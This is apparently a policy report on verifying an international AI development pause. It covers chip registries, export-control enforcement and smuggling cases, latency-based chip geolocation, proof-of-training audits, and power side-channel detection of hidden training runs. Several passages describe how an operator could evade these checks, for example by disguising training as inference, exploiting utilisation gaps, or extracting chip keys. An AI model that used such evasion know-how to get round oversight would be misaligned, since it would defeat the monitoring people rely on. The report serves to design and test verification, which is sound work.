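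Each country then decides whether to cheat. In Gan's example, cooperating is worth 2.5 to a country, before subtracting what it spends on monitoring. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time, but only 1.0 if it does and starts racing again. On average, cheating is worth less than cooperating once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%.

Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. If the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is about 0.383, so a shorter response time requires more monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than an open race, so neither country would accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, a 32% chance requires a response time of at least 6.9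 months.

| Month of the pause | Months to catch up | Findings needed per month | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, although the follower is still as far behind as when the pause began.

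The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until at least month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot hold at all. A one-month delay in restarting the leader's programme brings the date forward to month 14.8, and compute that doubles every three months brings it to month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research makes cooperation safer and extends the date to month 25.5.

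Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast. The example also fixes the time the follower has to respond to a cheating leader at 12 months. If that time shrinks too, the date could fall to month 12.4. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, even though in Gan's simulation the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. The general result is more robust than the date, since growing compute shortens the response time in nearly every version Gan tried.

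Deterrence in this model is also much weaker than MIRI would want. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Catching nine cheats out of ten within the first 12 months would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. MIRI thinks a single successful cheat could kill everyone, so it would presumably put a far higher value on cooperation than the one in Gan's example, but the governments paying for the inspectors might not.

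MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, and it restricts research into faster chips. These limits could slow the fall in response time in Gan's model, and the fall would stop if total compute stopped growing. MIRI also considered destroying existing chips, which might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but decided that the world would lose too much useful AI.

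## US chip export controls: can every AI chip be tracked?

MIRI's draft treaty would require countries to register almost every AI chip they own. No government has tried this, but the United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Sellers need a licence to send these chips to China and some other countries, and US officials try to detect chips that get there without one. This is the largest real test of tracking AI chips after they leave the factory, but it is imperfect. The controls apply only to exports and aim to keep chips out of certain countries, whereas a pause would require knowing where all AI chips are.

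### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Counting is easiest where a product passes through few hands, and an AI chip does so several times before it reaches a buyer.

The first bottleneck is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need ASML's machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024. Each machine is about the size of a bus and depends on ASML for parts and maintenance, so an inspector with ASML's records would know which factories worldwide can use this method.

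TSMC then fabricates the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say it makes "almost all" advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating. A standard wafer is 30 centimetres across and fits about 63 chips the size of an H100. A million H100s therefore need at least 16,000 wafers, and more in practice because some chips are defective. Anyone who knows how many wafers the factory processed can calculate the maximum number of chips it could have made.

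An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data to the processor quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. Counterpoint Research put their shares of shipments at 62%, 17% and 21% in the second quarter of 2025. Inspectors can count memory stacks and compare the result with the first count. Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks, so eight million stacks delivered for B200s should correspond to about a million finished chips. A large shortfall in finished chips would mean someone had stockpiled memory or failed to declare accelerators.

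In advanced packaging, a factory joins the processor and its memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative of comparable scale or quality. Packaging is probably the best stage to start registering chips, because each unit that leaves the plant is a complete accelerator that the manufacturer can test, number and give a digital identity.

After packaging, companies such as Super Micro build the accelerators into servers, usually eight per server, and sell the servers to cloud companies, resellers and other businesses in many countries. From this stage on, any count of the chips depends on what sellers and buyers report.

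Koopmanschap and Barten propose that governments track every chip to a monitored data centre, refuse transfers to anywhere else, and shut any factory they cannot monitor. They argue that nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex. But they expect theft in transit to become easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. The American controls have no inspectors following chips from factory to data centre, and they do not cover the accelerators that Chinese companies design and make in China.

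The concentration may not last, either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the period in which this concentration makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter. The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, is meant to extend that period by pressing American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. A former White House official told Reuters that negotiators had softened the bill, but that it would still stop exports of several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

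### How the rules define a controlled chip

The American rules define a controlled chip mainly by its speed. They use a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800 (989 × 16). It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, but each has half as many bits, so the score is the same. The EU's method of counting training compute does not adjust for bit length.

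Since October 2023, the strictest controls have covered data-centre chips that score at least 4,800, and those that score at least 1,600 and have a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a manufacturer could sell small, efficient chips that each scored below 4,800, and a buyer could connect many of them. A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips, starting at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

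The controls also depend on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres. If it did neither, the rules cover the chip only when it scores at least 4,800, which excludes most gaming cards.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Density | Position under the October 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 6.0 | Strictest tier |
| H100, H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Strictest tier |
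| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | Below both tiers |

The H800 and H20 exist because of these definitions. The original October 2022 rules covered fast chips only if they could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the H100's connections to other chips and sold this version in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. When the Commerce Department dropped the connection speed criterion in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which falls just under the second tier on both measures. The government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 without changing the general thresholds.

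Manufacturers would be less likely to redesign chips to avoid a pause registry if it included every chip built for AI, however slow. They redesign chips to avoid losing a market, and they have less reason to do so if the only consequence is an entry in a database. Registration would become a burden again if it also led to inspections, as in MIRI's draft.

### What China may buy

In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering licences for some stronger chips case by case, after previously refusing almost all of them. A chip qualifies if it scores below 21,000 and moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processor and more memory, meets both conditions. Blackwell, the next generation, does not, since a B200 scores about 36,000. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that H200 sales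 still required case-by-case approval in early December.

Congress is about to tighten chip export controls. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. At present, a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country without any chip leaving the location its export licence allows.

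Lawful sales also create a gap in tracking. Once a Chinese company owns an H200, the United States depends on the licence terms and Chinese cooperation to learn what happens to it. A pause agreement would have to rely on China to declare those chips.

### What enforcement has found

In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counted four US federal chip-smuggling cases since 2025. In one, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. It said they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

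A much larger case is still in court. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to an indictment that already named people connected with Super Micro. They allege that the defendants diverted servers containing Nvidia chips to China, including to customers with ties to the Chinese military, and that American inspections failed to detect this (AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). The case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion (Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026)). Prosecutors also say that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, played a role. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

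These cases show only the diversion that investigators noticed and could try to prove. The best-known estimate of the total, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A range that wide shows how poorly the controls track chips. A working register would have given the number of missing chips to within a few thousand.

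The same quantities look different when measured against a pause. MIRI's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s gives a rough conversion from dollars to chips:

| Source | Approximate H100s | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas case, $160 million | 5,100 | 5.7 days | 19 months |
| Super Micro case, $2.5 billion | 80,000 | 9 hours | 36 days |
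| Middle estimate for 2024 | 140,000 | 5 hours | 21 days |

The times assume 40% utilisation and a single cluster. Smuggled chips actually go to many buyers, who would have to bring them together, and the real number in the Super Micro case depends on which servers were involved and how many reached China. Even so, the smallest quantity in the table could exceed MIRI's limit in under a week. Export controls can work despite such losses, because they aim to keep China's total computing power below America's. But a pause with a low threshold has to prevent any one group from assembling a few thousand chips, or a few dozen in MIRI's version.

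Lack of money explains part of the record. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, has a small budget and outdated technology (Avellar 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case. Avellar expects even this to leave the bureau underfunded, and looks for methods that private companies and independent auditors could carry out.

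More staff would not close every gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls assume someone can check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and prevent banned customers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls do not provide any of these abilities.

Sellers can check buyers more thoroughly before a sale. Avellar recommends using software to search company filings for hidden owners, and comparing a customer's stated purpose with its actual line of business. Such checks might expose a shell company, but they cannot show where a chip is a year later. Physical inspections can, but they take a lot of labour, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake.

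### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can also help to prove its own location. The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key in each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature with the public key, which confirms that this particular chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.

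Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The delay then limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the verifier sends a request, the signal has travelled at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. Radio links and some newer cables carry signals about 50% faster, close to the speed of light in a vacuum, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 150 kilometres.

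A fast reply is strong evidence of a chip's location because an operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, about 1,900 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a chip replies to a Singapore server within 4 milliseconds, it must be less than 600 kilometres away, even assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. That rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A slow reply is weaker evidence, since a 30-millisecond reply could come from a chip in southern China or from one in Singapore on a congested network.

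### How accurate the check can be

Real delays always exceed the theoretical minimum. Cables follow roads and coastlines, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance in fibre, so a chip's 5-millisecond signing time adds 500 kilometres even if the chip sits beside the server. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a chip that signed faster than usual could then be farther away than the calculation allowed.

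The accuracy of a location check depends mostly on where the servers are. Singapore is an easy case because it is far from China. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border, so to rule out China, a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, including signing time, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed. With several servers in different directions, a verifier can draw a circle around each one and place the chip in the area where all the circles overlap. This is usually enough to identify a country or region but not a building.

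Locating a chip to within 100 kilometres is enough for most export licences. Enforcing a pause would require knowing that the chip was still inside a particular monitored data centre, and a circle of that radius can contain dozens. A server in the same building could give a much tighter limit, since a delay of ten microseconds corresponds to one kilometre. However, the chip would have to sign almost instantly, or the signing time would far exceed the signal's travel time. In a monitored building, inspectors might do better to check serial numbers and seals.

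The check also works only when a chip is switched on and connected. Avellar notes that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. If a stolen chip never contacts the server again, it will show up as missing, but the server cannot locate it. Investigators can still use missing replies to decide where to look. Avellar suggests using delay checks routinely and following up with an audit, in person or by video, when something looks wrong.

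Location checks are reliable only if the secret key stays in the chip. If someone extracted it, another device closer to the server could answer in the chip's place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that no design can withstand every attack by a state, so hardware used for governance should aim to make tampering evident, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. For location checks, this would mean combining remote replies with occasionally inspecting the chips in person.

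### What existing chips support, and Nvidia's position

Nvidia's data-centre chips, starting with the H100, already have much of what the method requires. They can produce signed reports about their identity and software, which let customers confirm that a chip is genuine and unaltered. Avellar's proposal builds on this feature, called attestation, so manufacturers would not need to design new chips. Older chips such as the A100 are harder to include.

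In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Reuters reported that it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies to Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services do, and that Blackwell chips would get it first. The tool shows that locating chips this way is practical. But customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler would have no reason to, so it does little to stop diversion.

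Nvidia has been less willing to accept mandatory tracking. In August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned it over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, the company published a statement opposing "kill switches" and backdoors in its chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

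Nvidia's engineers seem to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had said of the requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But the existence of Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for the basic delay check.

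The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to compulsory tracking on security grounds and compares it to the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration promoted this encryption device in the 1990s, and it included a way for the government to read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The center also argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale.

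The Clipper comparison fits some proposals better than others. Clipper gave outsiders access to private messages, whereas a delay check requires only a signature and a quick reply from the chip. The check doesn't have to give anyone control over the chip or access to its data, although badly written software could still introduce weaknesses. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect and operate. That would solve the problem of stolen chips that don't respond to checks, since a chip without a licence would be useless. It would also create the remote control that Nvidia opposes, and an attacker who took over the licensing system could shut down data centres around the world.

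### The Chip Security Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for the bill, argues that it would make export controls more effective and help keep China from using smuggled chips to power its AI models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

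The bill is now one of three export-control bills in the final House version of the defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which contains the Blackwell ban. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful campaign to remove another chip bill from that year's defence bill. Lawmakers' attitudes hardened after Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December 2026 about the diversion of chips to China.

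The Chip Security Act became weaker as it moved through Congress. The text Congress published in May 2025 required location verification within 180 days. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares that text with the version the committee approved in March 2026. Rehman is a blogger without legal training but quotes the relevant clauses in full.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
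|---|---|---|
| First security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Accepted mechanisms | Location verification | One of several, chosen by the Commerce Department |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms afterwards | Required if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the study |

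The amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June kept the one-year deadline for the first mechanism. If the law takes effect this month with the same schedule, exporters may not have to secure their chips until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. These are the latest permitted dates, so the Commerce Department could act sooner.

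The choice of mechanism matters as much as the schedule. One earlier draft on the House Rules Committee's website lists periodic audits at the customer's site, signal-based location checks, and certificates from American companies that they still control all their chips. A certificate might be adequate for a large American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia, which has a lot to lose from lying to the Commerce Department. It would be much weaker evidence in a pause, because the company would be vouching for its own compliance with a rule that limited its business.

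Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". An operator who knows when auditors will arrive can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. The quoted definition allows surprise visits but does not require them.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would instead give people who report smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Informants can reveal hidden owners and secret deliveries that no signal from a chip would show, and the rewards would cost the government little because they come out of the fines. The bill is not among the three that The Business Times lists in the defence package, so it would need to pass Congress another way.

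### From export records to a registry for a pause

Section 6(c) of the March version of the Chip Security Act comes close to creating a registry. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify a treaty. Avellar similarly sees export controls as a way to test methods that an international AI agreement would need.

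A registry for a pause would need more information. Each entry would have to give the chip's identity number and model, its owner, the building and cluster it belongs to, every transfer since the factory, the result of its latest check, and when it stopped working, if it has. At the failure rate Erben and colleagues gave, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 17,500 failures a year. Many of those chips work again after a restart or repair. But an operator that could remove chips from the registry just by reporting them permanently broken could build up a hidden stock of working ones, so inspectors would have to see the broken chips or watch their destruction.

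The Act's largest omission is the chips in American data centres, where the leading American laboratories do much of their training. It covers only chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would also miss many chips sold abroad before it took effect, including those whose owners nobody has identified. A pause that applied to American companies would need a domestic law requiring them to register their hardware.

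Such a registry would have to be extremely accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A registry that correctly located 99% of them would miss about 200,000. If those were H100s in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Most would probably be scattered and missing because of careless owners or bad records, but inspectors would have to check. With a threshold as low as MIRI's, they would have to investigate discrepancies of a few dozen chips.

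China is unlikely to accept a system in which its chips report to Nvidia or the US Commerce Department, especially after its regulators' complaints about the H20. The delay check does not require this, because anyone with a chip's public key can verify its signature. American and Chinese servers could test the same chips independently, and each government could compare the replies with its own copy of the registry. Both would still have to trust that the manufacturer had put each key in only one chip and had listed every chip it made. To confirm this, they would need inspectors at the packaging and testing plants. Most of these plants are in Taiwan, and the export controls do not currently require anyone to open them to inspectors.

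## Proof of training: checking what declared chips computed

A registry can record where every chip is, but not what each one is computing. The owner of a registered cluster could claim to be serving customers while training a banned model. Proof-of-training schemes are meant to detect this without making companies hand over their models, data or code.

Many later proposals build on the design in Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would log fingerprints of the models they train, and developers would keep a record of every run. Inspectors would then sample the chips and recompute parts of the record. Shavit assumes that a developer will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. Refusing an inspection would count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

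### Fingerprints in the chip's memory

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds a slice of the parameters, or weights, and updates it after every training step. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the chip at random moments to copy the slice, about once every ten days in his main example.

The developer stores the copy. The firmware calculates a hash, a short string that acts as the copy's fingerprint, and saves it where the developer cannot alter it. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but changing even one weight would change the hash, so the developer cannot swap in other weights later. Because the snapshots happen at random times, the developer also cannot load innocuous weights just before one.

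A slice contains millions or billions of numbers, and a different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. The hash is therefore strong evidence that this chip once held part of a particular model, but it does not show how the developer made the model or how many operations that took.

### The record of the run

The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. For every weight snapshot that inspectors find, the developer must provide a transcript that leads to it. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can calculate the run's total operations from the model's size and the amount of data.

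Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and it might not give the same result because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic build up over time. But *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of training, notes that short stretches are reproducible apart from small rounding differences. Inspectors can therefore choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, retrain from the first of each pair on the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the second.

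A match shows that the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the developer actually took them. For example, a company might present one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced, to keep every run below a threshold. Shavit would require developers to generate the starting weights of every run from a known random-number formula, so that inspectors could recognise a run that began from already trained weights. Developers would also log a hash of their data and settings before training, which would make it harder to invent a transcript afterwards.

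Nobody has proved that such tests catch every forgery. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list further tests, such as checking that a model has memorised its most recent training data best, as real models do. They add that researchers have tried these tests only in limited experiments. Shavit points out that inspectors have an advantage because they can keep some tests secret until the developer has committed to a transcript.

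The recomputation would take place in a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript. It later loads the real data into the cluster, which checks that the data match the hashes, recomputes the chosen stretches and outputs a pass or a fail.

### How many chips to inspect

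Inspectors need to find only one chip with a snapshot from the banned run. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips took part. Each random check has a 99% chance of missing them, so the probability that 300 checks find at least one is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This assumes that every chip involved has logged a snapshot. If chips log one every ten days on average, about 5% of the chips in a 30-day run will have logged none. The probability then falls to 94%, and inspectors need 314 checks to get back to 95%.

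The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips a run uses, so small runs in large stocks are the hardest to find. The table gives the yearly checks needed for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The figures are Shavit's, except the row for 10^24 operations, which applies his formula to MIRI's proposed limit.

| Operations in the run | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
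|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10^24 | 7,640 | 764,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

The table assumes H100s running at peak speed. Real runs are less efficient, so they need more chips and are easier to find. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps a cheater, because inspectors have more chances to check each chip.

Snapshots from the first part of a run don't prove that it crossed the threshold, since the developer could still have stopped below it. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold. Inspectors can compensate by looking for runs half as large, but this roughly doubles the number of checks.

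Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could police training runs of 10^25 operations worldwide, if each checked 1,000 chips a year and the world had ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 operations would require about 2,300 inspectors by the same calculation. That would be a large agency, but it would cost little compared with the value of the chips.

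A more serious gap is that the same chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no reliable way for the firmware to identify which jobs it should log. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips whose owners had agreed to monitoring, but a pause could not leave that choice to owners.

### Repeating a run exactly

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Chips in a large cluster do not always add numbers in the same order, so inspectors who recompute a stretch of training normally have to accept a near match. This means a cheater may be able to make small changes without being detected.

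Two projects in 2026 eliminated these differences on a small scale. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports replaying 300 steps of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, and matching every bit. At 5.48 seconds a step, this was about 27 minutes of training. The researchers also removed parts of the record and found, for example, that without its link to the starting model, a developer could swap in a different one undetected.

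The company Gensyn went further with Open-1B, which it trained from scratch on many chips. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that Gensyn fixed the order of the data, the additions within each chip, and the exchanges between chips. Anyone can replay any step of the run on a single ordinary machine and get exactly the same result.

Gensyn published the model, its data and every checkpoint. A leading laboratory would not do this, but it could use the same method and let inspectors replay the steps in a trusted cluster. It would have to adopt the method before training began. *OVIG* (2026) warns that making training reproducible can raise its cost, and proposes a cheaper audit that accepts small differences within a margin based on experiments.

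With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs, so nobody has to rerun it. Shavit considered these proofs too inefficient for large models in 2023, and *OVIG* still calls them costly and difficult to deploy at scale. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include inspectors on site, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include rerunning declared work.

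### Measuring from outside the chip

Shavit's scheme relies on firmware in chips that the developer owns. Baker and colleagues look for evidence that does not depend on those chips. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which might eventually catch a violation on its own:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps that record the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure physical quantities such as power
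4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence.

The last three depend on people and can also help find undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. A run can exceed MIRI's limit with far less than that, so a treaty with such a low threshold would need more sensitive methods than most they describe.

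**Network taps.** A tap copies some of the data that servers exchange, and inspectors compare the copies with the work the owner declared. Taps between servers could handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so they would have to record random samples. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. Baker and colleagues write that no one has yet solved the problem of telling from the samples whether a cluster did only its declared work.

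In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose routing all traffic in or out of a data centre through a gateway that sends inspectors a hash of each record. The proposal builds partly on the "digital perimeters" that Ben Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have the owner load the original data into a sealed facility and replay the work there. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

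The gateway would also overwrite spare fields in each packet and even out the packet's timing, so that nobody could hide a message in either. Both sides could watch the hashes through passive optical splitters, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, but they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

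The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself. It would therefore be less of an obstacle to a company that wants to use the model on site, for example to speed up its own AI research.

**Compute accounting.** Inspectors can also check whether the declared work is enough to explain how long the chips were busy:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best possible utilisation)

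Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares permitted work amounting to 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, this work would take 6.9 million chip-hours, nearly the whole total. But if the company's engineers secretly achieved 50%, the work would take only 5.6 million, leaving 1.6 million chip-hours for a hidden run of about 3 × 10^24 operations.

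A gap of that size matters little under a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it is three times MIRI's limit. Baker and colleagues likewise conclude that external measurement works best where a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern. Power readings might narrow the gap, since extra computation uses extra electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) treats the size of that reduction as an open question and derives an upper limit on the computation that a given power record could hide.

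### Telling training from inference

Several research teams have tried to identify the type of computation a chip is running, rather than estimate the amount. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power dips briefly each time it updates the weights.

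Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested detection software on each disguise after training it on the others. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a special rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%, but a new disguise might need another rule.

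In the method tested in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the inspector first records the chip's supply current while it does its declared work, and software later raises an alarm if the current looks different. Inspectors therefore don't have to anticipate how an operator might disguise training. In a test on one H200 with a small model, the software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the first recording, the software could learn to treat training as normal. Inspectors can check for this by running some training themselves and seeing whether the alarm goes off, though Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording.

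The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, probes on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips changing behaviour at once, as they would in a large training run.

A single meter for a whole building would be much cheaper. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that takes 20 readings a second, though two would be enough. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training from up to 73% of the five-minute checks, but a full day of monitoring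 caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result, and in the worst case more than tripled it. These results are encouraging for a pause, because a cheater would need more chips and would still risk detection, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

Chips can also measure their own power and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses these readings to identify training without slowing the chips down. This requires no extra hardware, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's software supplies the readings and could falsify them.

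### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

All these methods look for updates to a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation happens before an update, while the model writes many answers and another program scores them. Writing the answers is inference, so each chip does the same work as it would when serving a customer.

Inference can make up nearly all of a training run's computation, as AlphaGo Zero's searches did. The chips that generate the answers may never update weights, and they can be in a different cluster from the chips that do. A probe on one of them would correctly identify inference but miss the training run that the inference was part of.

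The 2026 trials have not dealt with this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson tested ordinary fine-tuning, while Kimpson and colleagues simulated chips that all train in step. A building full of chips that write answers would lack the rhythm that their meter detects.

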